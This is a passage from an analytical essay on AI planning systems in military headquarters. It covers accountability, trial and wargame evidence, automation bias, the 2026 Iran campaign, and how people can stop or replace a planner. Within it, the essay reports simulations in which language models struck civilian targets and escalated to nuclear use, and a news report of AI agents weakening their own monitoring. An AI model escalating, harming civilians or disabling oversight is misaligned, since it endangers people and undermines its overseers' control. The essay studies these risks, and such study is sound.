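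The answer may still be hard to judge. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect the Adaptive Staff to generate many options "often invisible to the human eye", and warn that commanders may struggle to trace how it reached a recommendation. They also quote the saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and accept that AI agents put the value of planning at risk. The full staff learned about the second track through the woods by arguing for two days. The system may report that the roadblock fails, but somebody has to know the ground well enough to doubt it. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen adds that users without training in AI and analysis tend to let models do their critical thinking.

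So a court can hold the commander responsible for the plan. Whether he can explain why he approved this plan and not another depends on whether he can search the alternatives and whether anyone around him can judge what he finds. The third view guarantees only legal responsibility. That responsibility may deter careless approval, but a trial afterwards does not help the families in the village.

### Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

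Critics of military AI fear a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. This could happen if the commander could not have foreseen the software's error.

Miller thinks the gap is small because an error is unforeseeable only the first time, and armies already accept this with other technology. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unknown fault, the commander has probably not broken the law. But she must have the fault investigated, and if she keeps using the bombs where they might malfunction again, she may be criminally liable. This reasoning covers a repeated fault in one system, but a planning system that its developer retrains every few weeks may produce a new kind of unforeseeable error each time.

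Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Filler reports the worry that fast systems turn commanders into "liability-bearing bottlenecks", who answer for decisions they had no practical chance to change, while senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control. Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that each feels like a technician. If the strike kills the families, investigators will find an officer's signature on the order. They may look less hard at the general who cut the staff from fourteen planners to four officers, or at whoever decided that radio reports didn't need to be entered into the system.

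Miller notes that command responsibility applies at every level, and that a senior commander who gave subordinates a false picture of a system's reliability may face discipline. Filler would divide responsibility according to each party's authority. Developers would answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use the system, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules around it. He attributes any remaining gap in responsibility to institutional choices rather than the technology.

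Filler's best argument is that a planning system can record the information it used and every plan it dropped. Human decisions under stress are opaque too, and officers forget or misremember why they rejected an option. After a strike on a village, investigators could use the record to see whether a safer plan existed, when the system discarded it and whether the commander asked about it. This could make the commander more accountable than one whose staff settled the matter in conversation. Filler adds that the record is only evidence, and that a person still has to answer for what it contains.

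Fear of prosecution might also lead an army to prefer software that keeps few records. A commander is more exposed if a searchable log shows that he ignored a plan that would have spared the village. If the system deletes its discarded plans, there is less he should have known. Miller's definition would count against such a system, because nobody could properly investigate its errors, but the definition is a proposal, not a binding rule. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the customary rules on precautions expressly require an army to keep the plans its software rejects. The claim that AI can make command more accountable therefore depends on records that armies remain free not to keep.

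## What tests and operations show about machine plans and the people who review them

The risk a commander takes by signing a machine's plan depends on how often such plans are bad and whether anyone in the headquarters would notice. Public evidence on both is limited. It consists of air force trials, army exercises, simulated crises and one large air campaign, and much of it concerns software that newer models have surpassed.

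### The Nellis trial

Advocates of AI planning most often quote a result from a 2025 US Air Force experiment, the third in a series called DASH. Seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, built planning tools, and American, Canadian and British operators used them in a simulated battle. In a typical problem, a bomber could reach its target by several routes, each with different dangers and different needs for tankers, intelligence and attacks on air defences.

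In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action met the same standard.

Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. This is a narrow test. At the river, the strike on the depot would still be viable after the families had moved into the village, because the aircraft would have enough fuel and the bombs would still suit the target. A viable plan may also be unfinished. One operator, an American lieutenant, called some of the outputs 80 per cent solutions, which gave her a starting point.

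The comparison also favours the machine, since it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Richards and Arrington add that the vendor of that tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a common format and translated the written material before the software was given the problem. Somebody in a headquarters under attack would have to do this work first. The sprint lasted two weeks, and its simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but Henley does not report how many plans there were or who judged them.

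In the previous trial, in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. They answered in under ten seconds but were only about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. When one adjustment can change a tool's score this much, the score is a poor guide to how the next version will perform.

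Supporters of a ban want officers who can redo a machine's plan. The human score of 48 per cent is a problem for that argument, because if officers in a hurry get only about half their own plans right, their version is a poor check on the machine's. But these operators had minutes, while the full staff at the river had two days, so the trial doesn't show how well a staff plans when it has time.

The result best supports using the tools alongside people. A draft that takes one minute leaves officers 18 of their usual 19 minutes to test and finish it. The trial did not include a headquarters that had dismissed its planners, so it is weak evidence for replacing them.

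### Language models in Army exercises

The US Army War College got less encouraging results. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in experiments with staff officers from the Army's Northern Command, language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography, or retain material that no longer fitted into the text they can process at once. Each weakness would matter at the river, where a planner needs to add up bridging loads, know which road leads to which bank, and remember on the fourth day what the engineers reported on the first.

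Wilcox and Metcalf also describe two exercises from July 2025. Both used Donovan, the Scale AI platform from the CSIS study of staff designs. For one exercise, they identify the underlying model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at mathematics, and developers now routinely connect them to calculators, maps and databases. The finding about calculation is therefore poor evidence about a system that an army would buy today. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that the technology has already advanced.

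In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. But neither they nor the model brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention but the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

One exercise with one older model can't establish Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent because it predicts from past data. The students missed Taiwan as well. The exercise does show that adding a model to a group may not correct the group's blind spots. An army that expects software to replace the officer who asks unexpected questions should specifically test whether the software can raise them.

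### How often models choose unlawful targets

A quick, feasible plan can still be a crime. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) would produce such plans. In each of 90 simulated air conflicts, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

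Every model chose some civilian targets:

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

The models also chose targets with more expected deaths as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

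In each run, six countries took three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. A program that picked at random from the list would have hit about 42 civilian targets, so even Llama, with three or four, chose them far less often than chance. But the law doesn't permit even occasional attacks on civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall offers no human baseline, and admits that the list may have encouraged aggression because half the options were strikes. The death figures are rough and useful only for comparing models.

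The differences between the models matter more for policy than the totals. Drinkall argues that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A headquarters that switched suppliers could change how its plans treat villages without changing its orders or procedures. This supports a new legal review whenever a developer replaces or retrains the model. Existing law can accommodate such reviews without a ban.

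A simple filter that removed all five civilian targets from the list would have stopped every civilian strike in the simulation, because each target was labeled. The village at the river has no such label. A patrol has to report whether it is empty, and a filter that relied on yesterday's data would let the strike through.

### Deadlines and escalation

An AI planner might also make a war larger. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by small changes in how the scenario was presented.

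Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns of play. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

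Of the models tested, a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model, but with one it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. It never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that point twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one, a rule that Payne included to imitate accidents.

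The study included only twenty-one games and had no human players for comparison. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. Some prompts also pushed the models towards risk, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Playing a president in a nuclear crisis is also a very different task from planning a river crossing.

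Two of the findings still bear on staff work. First, GPT-5.2 would have looked restrained in a safety test without a deadline, but a division nearly always plans against one. Whoever approves a planning system should therefore test it with and without time pressure. Second, a model that never considers a concession might never offer a commander the option of waiting or pulling back. A human staff could add that option, or a rule could require every set of plans to include one. The escalation studies therefore support testing planning systems and limiting what they may propose, and support a ban only where nobody could notice the missing option.

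### Why reviewers accept bad plans

All these tests rest on the assumption that the machine's mistakes matter because people might follow them. Automation bias makes this more likely. It can also keep people from looking for a problem because the machine gave no warning, which is the greater danger at the river. If the system doesn't flag the families' arrival, the four officers may never ask whether anyone has moved into the village.

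Reliability makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner gets 97 per cent of its plans right, as the best tool at Nellis did, and its errors are independent. An officer who reviews 20 plans has a 54 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones. An officer who sees none will reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and may check less carefully when a bad plan does arrive.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a security setting, with suggestions from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short introductory course could make officers worse reviewers than no course at all, but that thorough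 training helps. The participants were members of the public doing a simple task, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among trained planners.

The War College saw the bias among officers in a wargame about the Pacific on 18 July 2025. A team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it and noticed the flaw only after thirty minutes, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They describe the players' behaviour as anchoring, in which the first proposal a group sees limits what it considers afterwards.

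This is a single anecdote, as they acknowledge, and it partly supports each side. The officers found the error because they knew enough about resources to recognise it, which favours keeping people who could do the planning themselves. But being able to plan did not stop them from starting with the machine's answer, so a ban on replacing staff would not remove the bias. The instructors had already discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Requiring officers to write down their own view first takes little effort, and it would help a staff of fourteen as much as a staff of four.

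At Nellis, the organisers treated the operators' growing trust in the tools as a success, but it was one only if the operators also became better at spotting bad plans. A more useful experiment would hide errors in some of the plans, such as an inhabited village marked as empty or a route over a bridge that cannot bear the load, and count how many the reviewers found. If four officers with a planning system caught as many errors as fourteen planners without one, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

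### Who decides which options the commander sees

Even a reviewer free of automation bias can judge only the options they are shown. In the July 2025 trial of weapon choices, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, an officer would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output.

Somebody or something therefore has to shorten the list, and that choice is part of the decision. Suppose 30 of the 300 plans for the river crossing would spare the village, but all 30 take at least six hours longer than the fastest plan. If the system ranks by speed and shows the top three, the commander will see none of those 30. He may compare the three carefully and choose the best without knowing that he has put saving six hours ahead of sparing the village.

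The other options shown also affect how a commander judges a plan. A plan that would kill three civilians looks moderate beside one that would kill twelve and one that would lose a battalion. If the system had shown it beside a slower plan that would kill none, the commander might have hesitated. Human staffs can also steer a commander, sometimes deliberately, by presenting their favourite between two options that nobody would pick. But on a staff of fourteen officers, there is a fair chance that somebody disagrees with the briefing.

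According to Human Rights Watch, decision-makers base their legal judgement on the system's picture of events, which they cannot check for themselves, and the screen may not show where that picture is wrong. If a commander asks for a plan that avoids inhabited places, the system will avoid those listed as inhabited, but the plan may still put unlisted ones at risk.

Adding reviewers would not solve this on its own, because fourteen officers who receive the same three options from the same data are nearly as limited as four. A second source of information and a way to search the discarded plans would help, and a safeguards rule could include both. A ban would do more only if it made officers develop at least one option before they saw the machine's, because a staff gains little from an ability to plan that it never uses.

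### What AI did in the campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest case so far of AI helping a force to plan attacks. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a CNN (2026) transcript of his briefing. More than 4,000 of these were "dynamic", meaning they appeared during the fighting. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) also gives the total of more than 13,000. At another briefing, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that more than 15,000 enemy targets had been hit in the conflict, according to PBS News' *Hesgeth says more than 15,000 enemy targets have been hit*, so the figures may depend on whose strikes officials include.

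The pace of targeting was highest at the start. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post for 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks in part to AI. Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted about 6,000 targets in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and more than 11,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026).

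AI's part in this is less clear than the totals. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force writes that the Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an extra layer of reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days took seconds. Moneycontrol Hindi's *96 घंटे में 2000 बम* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon court filing, xAI's Grok also had a role in strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. None of these accounts shows how many targets a machine proposed first, how many people checked each one or how often they rejected one.

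AI did not replace the staff in this campaign. In the same briefing, Caine thanked his own staff and the officers at Central Command for working day and night to prepare options. So the war provides evidence about speed and review, but not about what would have happened with a quarter of the officers.

In the opening hours, a US missile strike on a girls' school in the town of Minab killed more than 165 people, many of them children. PBS News cites an Associated Press report that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) covers the argument about AI targeting that followed. The reports do not establish that AI selected the school, and outdated information can mislead both human and machine planners. If old data was the cause, the planning process lacked someone with the time and the duty to ask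 when anyone had last looked at the building. Speeding up planning does not add that person, and it may leave existing reviewers less time for each target.

Early US experiments with military AI in Somalia don't support the claim, common among supporters of AI planning, that it will reduce civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when AI entered targeting, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, and the software was far cruder than today's.

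The war also raises doubts about whether faster planning wins wars. The White House announced in April that the campaign had met its objectives. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Much of that failure is political, and no rule about staffs would have prevented it. But it shows another gap in the Nellis measure, since a campaign can consist of thousands of viable plans and still not achieve its purpose.

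### Minutes per target

Dividing 13,000 targets by 38 days gives about 342 a day. The number of people who reviewed them is not in the published totals, but it is easy to work out what a given number could have done. Take ten reviewers who each work a twelve-hour day and do nothing else. Together they have 7,200 minutes:

| Period | Targets a day | Minutes per target with one reviewer each | Minutes per target with two reviewers each |
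|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 7 | 4 |
| First 13 days | 462 | 16 | 8 |
| All 38 days | 342 | 21 | 11 |

A staff of 100 reviewers could give each target in the average day three and a half hours of one person's time. Four reviewers, the number of officers in the small headquarters at the river, could give each target about eight minutes. So the daily total alone isn't enough to show that the review in Iran was careless.

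The average also combines two kinds of target. Roughly 9,000 were not dynamic, and officers may have studied many of these for months before the war, in which case they only had to check on the day that nothing had changed. The other 4,000 or so, about 105 a day, appeared during the fighting. If the ten reviewers had worked on nothing else, they could have spent more than an hour on each of these, but a mobile missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes.

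Reviewers may also spend less time on a check than they have available. The Israeli intelligence officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's nominations may have had longer. A useful safeguard would therefore cover both the number of approvals and what reviewers check, such as when somebody last observed the site and who lives nearby.

### Time pressure that a force creates for itself

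The time available partly determines which precautions are feasible. Human Rights Watch accepts this but argues that feasibility is "not infinitely elastic". If a force causes the shortage of time itself, by choosing an AI method that leaves less time to verify targets and protect civilians, it can't use that shortage to excuse skipping precautions.

Under Human Rights Watch's argument, a force may move fast if it still takes the precautions it could have taken at a slower pace it was free to choose. This is narrower than a ban on all self-imposed deadlines. Forces create most of their own deadlines. For example, a commander may attack before dawn to achieve surprise, so his staff has to be ready by then. The law has never required armies to fight slowly, and a ban on all such deadlines would forbid most offensives.

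Officers defend speed by citing its benefits. In the Washington Institute analysis, Brennan credits AI with more than faster targeting. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Jensen and Strohmeyer's argument that an outnumbered force may survive only by acting first also supports speed, because it implies that the enemy sets the pace.

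Lack of time is a good reason for a brief check on some targets but not on others. A launcher that is about to fire may leave only a few minutes for review, while the attacker can choose when to strike a depot or weapons factory that will still be there tomorrow. Most of the targets in Iran were not dynamic, so a commander who says there was no time to check them should have to explain what would have been lost by waiting another hour.

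Speed can also create time for review, if officers use the hours that software saves to check strikes rather than prepare more of them. Central Command's figures don't show how its officers divided the time they saved, but the 1,000 targets in the first day suggest that much of it went into more strikes. Brennan values the speed but concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which takes training as well as time.

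A force could satisfy Human Rights Watch's argument by adding reviewers or approving fewer strikes, so the argument does not by itself justify banning AI planning systems. It is strongest against buying a faster planner while cutting staff. If a headquarters goes from fourteen reviewers to four and keeps attacking at the same rate, the reviewers' time per target falls by 71 per cent. The commander would have chosen that cut, so he could not use it to explain why nobody asked who was in the village.

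## Whether stopping a planning system restores human control

Reviewers will sometimes approve a bad plan, so the case for safeguards depends on what people can still do after the orders have gone out. Supporters of safeguards say people can stop the system. Supporters of a ban reply that a headquarters that stops its only planner has no plan and nobody to write one. The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, and preventing one strike is much easier than running an operation.

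### Why halting a planner is harder than halting a weapon

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with older machines that people have had to learn to stop. An escalator is the simplest, since anyone can press the button and the danger usually ends at once. Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the process had contained. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate.

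A planning system is harder to stop safely than a drone circling above a depot, because several units may already be carrying out orders that only make sense together.

Perez lists six places where people can halt an AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, but none is enough on its own. If the model stops producing text, instructions it has already issued may still be carried out. Cutting the power does not undo messages already sent or orders already placed, and it may destroy the logs that show what the system did.

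*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with AI coding agents, describes stops that left people unsure what state their work was in. In one kind of case, a capped schedule kept running. In another, the software showed an error for a change that had succeeded. To recover, people had to work out what had run, what the agent had saved and what had reached outside systems. An officer who stops a planning system has to do the same for battalions, some of which may have already radioed the order to their companies.

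*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for operators to be able to redirect an agent and reverse its actions, as well as halt it. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. Armies can easily reverse some orders, such as by recalling trucks, but they can't recover the hours spent on the road or hide a movement the enemy has already seen.

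### Five conditions for an effective stop

A stop restores control over planning only if five things are true:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. That person has the authority to stop the system, or can quickly reach somebody who has.
3. They act while a stop can still prevent most of the harm.
4. The system complies, and so do the units that have its orders.
5. A fallback can take over the planning.

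If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

Control requires the fifth condition, even though cancelling the strike is enough to save the village. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A commander who can only stop the system can refuse its plans, but he still needs someone or something that can work out another route across the river for his division.

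The evidence about reviewers bears most directly on the condition that someone notices the fault. Some faults are also hard to notice because they build up slowly. Perez describes an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step seems to justify stopping it. A planning system could similarly favour the southern road a little more in each day's estimate until the northern site was no longer considered.

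California's rules for oil refineries are a useful model for deciding who should have the authority to order a stop. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Under similar rules, any officer could pause the strike, while the commander would decide what to do about the crossing.

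Giving many people the authority to stop the system also creates a risk. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An enemy who could imitate a staff officer could paralyse a division this way, so the system must check who is giving the stop order. That check takes time and may not work when the radios fail.

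People with the authority to stop something often don't use it. Perez reports that pilots abort only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest that rehearsing how to stop a system matters as much as having a way to stop it.

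Some military writers expect that there will be no time to stop a planning system. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that any force that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. His prediction assumes AI that can do every cognitive task as well as people, and it applies more to the opening battles of future wars than to a four-day river crossing. He also concludes that officers will need as deep an understanding of war as possible, which conflicts with an army's hope of saving money on officers.

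A stop order may also fail to arrive. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants the US military to organise AI agents as subordinates that pursue a commander's intent even when he is unreachable, and to build trust by watching how they perform when cut off. A stop switch would not work on such agents while they are cut off, which is when it is most needed. Permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it would work better, because the system would then stop if contact were lost.

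ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that recent AI agents had sometimes weakened their own monitoring. A stop should therefore not depend on the planner's cooperation. Perez would base the stop on controls that the agent can't alter, such as the power to close the accounts it acts through. Those controls don't help with the other half of the fourth condition, because a company of soldiers that has lost radio contact will keep following its last order.

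Stops are rare in the public record of AI failures. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from a database of AI harms, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 kept for analysis. When incidents involved physical harm or AI agents, the reason was usually that nobody had the technical means to do it. The figure probably makes stopping look harder than it is, because a database of harms leaves out most faults that someone caught early. The database also includes deepfakes and fraud, which have little in common with staff work.

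### The river crossing, hour by hour

The small headquarters shows how quickly the value of a stop can fall. Suppose its system sends out all the orders for the strike and the crossing as soon as the commander approves the plan:

| Time | What happens | What a stop could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The commander approves the plan and the orders go out | Nearly everything, but nobody has a reason to stop |
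| 20:00 | The bridging trucks start down the southern road | The trucks can turn back, at the cost of several hours |
| 21:00 | Families move into the village | The strike is still preventable, but nobody at headquarters knows of the families |
| 22:30 | A patrol reports them by radio | An officer can cancel the strike with three and a half hours to spare |
| 02:00 | Aircraft destroy the depot | Nothing for the people in the village |
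| 21:00 the next night | The first battalion starts to cross | The commander can still keep most of the division on the near bank |
| 23:00 | The battalion is across, and the bridge is half built | Stopping would leave several hundred soldiers alone on the far bank |

At 22:30 the first four conditions can all hold. The officer understands the report, has the power to freeze the strike, does so at once and reaches the air base, so the families are safe.

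The plan for the crossing assumed that the strike on the depot would leave the enemy guns short of ammunition. If the officer cancels only the strike, the trucks keep moving and the division crosses the next night in front of guns that can still draw ammunition from the depot, so correcting one order makes another more dangerous. Somebody has to find every order that relied on the strike, and in this headquarters the system may hold the only record of them.

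The officers should therefore avoid switching the system off completely if they can. The software worked properly at 22:30 but lacked a fact. Once an officer enters the patrol's report, the system can list the orders that depended on the depot and draft new ones, perhaps within minutes. Interruption works best when the fault is a missing fact, because the officers can then use the corrected system to replan, and it may do so faster than fourteen officers could.

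This doesn't work if the headquarters can no longer trust the system. Suppose the patrol's report had arrived at 21:30 and the system had still marked the village as empty. The officers would not know whether the system had lost one message, whether a recent update had damaged it, or whether the enemy was feeding it false data. Asking it for a new plan would be reckless, so the plan would have to come from people or an independent system.

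Suppose also that nobody changed the order to cross. By 23:00 the next night, the guns are firing at the bridge. Halting leaves the battalion on the far bank without support, while continuing puts more soldiers under fire but may get them all into cover sooner. No general rule settles which is better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, defines the problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with them. Requiring officers to stop whenever they are in doubt could get people killed here. To choose well, the commander has to do the staff's work of comparing two plans, in a few minutes.

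### What full replacement does to the fallback

If no officer could redo the planning in time, the fifth condition fails whenever the system itself is at fault, because the system has replaced the staff who would have taken over. How badly it fails depends on how many officers remain and how much they still practise planning.

The full staff needed fourteen planners for two days, or 28 planner-days, to produce the original plan, not counting help from the specialist sections. Four equally skilled officers would need seven days, but the division has to be across within four days. On the night the patrol reports, the officers have less than one day before the crossing, so even without sleep they could do only about a seventh of the work.

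Officers who take over when a planning system is stopped are probably less skilled at planning than the staff it replaced, because they have mostly read finished plans and had little practice making them. Two-week trials such as the one at Nellis are too short to show how fast planning skills fade, so an army that intends to rely on a human fallback would have to measure this itself.

The older tools may disappear along with the skills. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used to analyse data. This makes everyday work simpler, but officers who must plan without Maven would have fewer programs to fall back on, and younger officers might never have used those that remain.

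The Pentagon has already had to withdraw one widely used AI model. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon meant to remove the company's products by the end of August but took about two months longer because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report that draws on the BBC. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the classified work as still being moved to other models.

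The Pentagon turned to other companies' AI, including OpenAI's and Google's. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. The dispute was over terms of use, and nobody needed Claude to stop within hours, so the case is weak evidence about an emergency halt. But it suggests that deactivation can be slow once a model is built into many systems, and that the most likely fallback for one AI system is another. A second system from a different supplier could satisfy the fifth condition if it doesn't share the first one's faulty data. Control would then depend on having two AI systems, and people would still be unable to plan without AI.

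### Whether a reserve staff and drills would be enough

Supporters of safeguards can reply that an army doesn't need a full staff in every headquarters. It could keep a reserve staff that takes over when a system fails, and hold regular drills in planning by hand.

Keeping reserve planners in case the system is stopped would reduce or eliminate the savings in staff. Suppose an army with three divisions cuts the planners in each from fourteen to four, saving 30 posts. If it then forms one reserve staff of fourteen for all three divisions, it still saves 16 posts, just over half the original savings. If it forms a separate reserve of fourteen for each division, it has 54 planners, up from 42 before the cuts.

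The shared reserve works only if the divisions need it at different times. They probably all use the same software, so a fault that makes one commander stop his system gives the other two a reason to stop theirs. The reserve could then help one division while the others waited.

Local knowledge is a harder problem. A reserve staff that first hears of the river at 22:30 has to learn the roads, the enemy and the state of the division before it can plan. It could avoid this by following every operation from the start and keeping its own estimates, but then it would be doing a staff's work every day, and the army would have moved its planners elsewhere rather than replacing them with an AI system.

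Moving the other planners far behind the front could still be worthwhile, because a small headquarters is harder for the enemy to find. The army would keep that advantage and the system's speed, but give up the savings in posts. However, the headquarters would depend on a radio or satellite link, and jamming could cut it off from both its software and its reserve planners. Richards and Arrington warn of a fine line between optimising a headquarters and creating "single points of failure", and the link would be one.

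Drills cost less than a reserve staff. If the four officers planned by hand one day a week, they would keep much of their skill and be more willing to use the switch. With only four people, though, their fallback plan would have to be much simpler. Perez proposes something similar for hospitals, banks and utilities, which would have to maintain a defined minimum service while their AI was down, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments.

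If its planning system is stopped, a division might at minimum need to halt safely, keep its units supplied and produce one plain plan within a day. Four practised officers could perhaps manage that, though they would probably postpone the crossing and would test one option instead of the three the full staff tested. An army that accepts such delays can keep most of its savings, but one that wants to continue at full tempo without its software saves very little because it needs nearly all its planners.

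Reserves and drills can therefore restore a limited kind of control, by making it safe to stop the system and giving a commander a slower way to continue. They don't settle where the next generation of planners will come from. A reserve formed today would consist of officers who learned the work on real staffs, but in fifteen years it might consist of people who had only ever planned in drills.

### What a stop is worth

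A simple model from AI research shows that the value of a stop depends on the person who uses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Taking the action has value *U*, which may be negative, and switching off has value 0.

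If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting. The gain from waiting, compared with the best the robot could do without asking, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E means the average, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. If the human presses the switch at random, the system can't do better by waiting for the human than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike. They also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

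"The Off-Switch Game" examines when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The same reasoning applies to a commander deciding whether a switch makes a planning system safe enough to use, because the option to stop the system is only as useful as the commander's judgement of the plan.

Take an invented example. Suppose 80 per cent of a system's plans are worth +10 each and 20 per cent are worth −50, because they kill civilians or lose a battalion. Without any review, the average plan is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 50) = −2. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the bad plans, and a stop averts a share *r* of the harm, the average becomes

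8 − 10(1 − *cr*)

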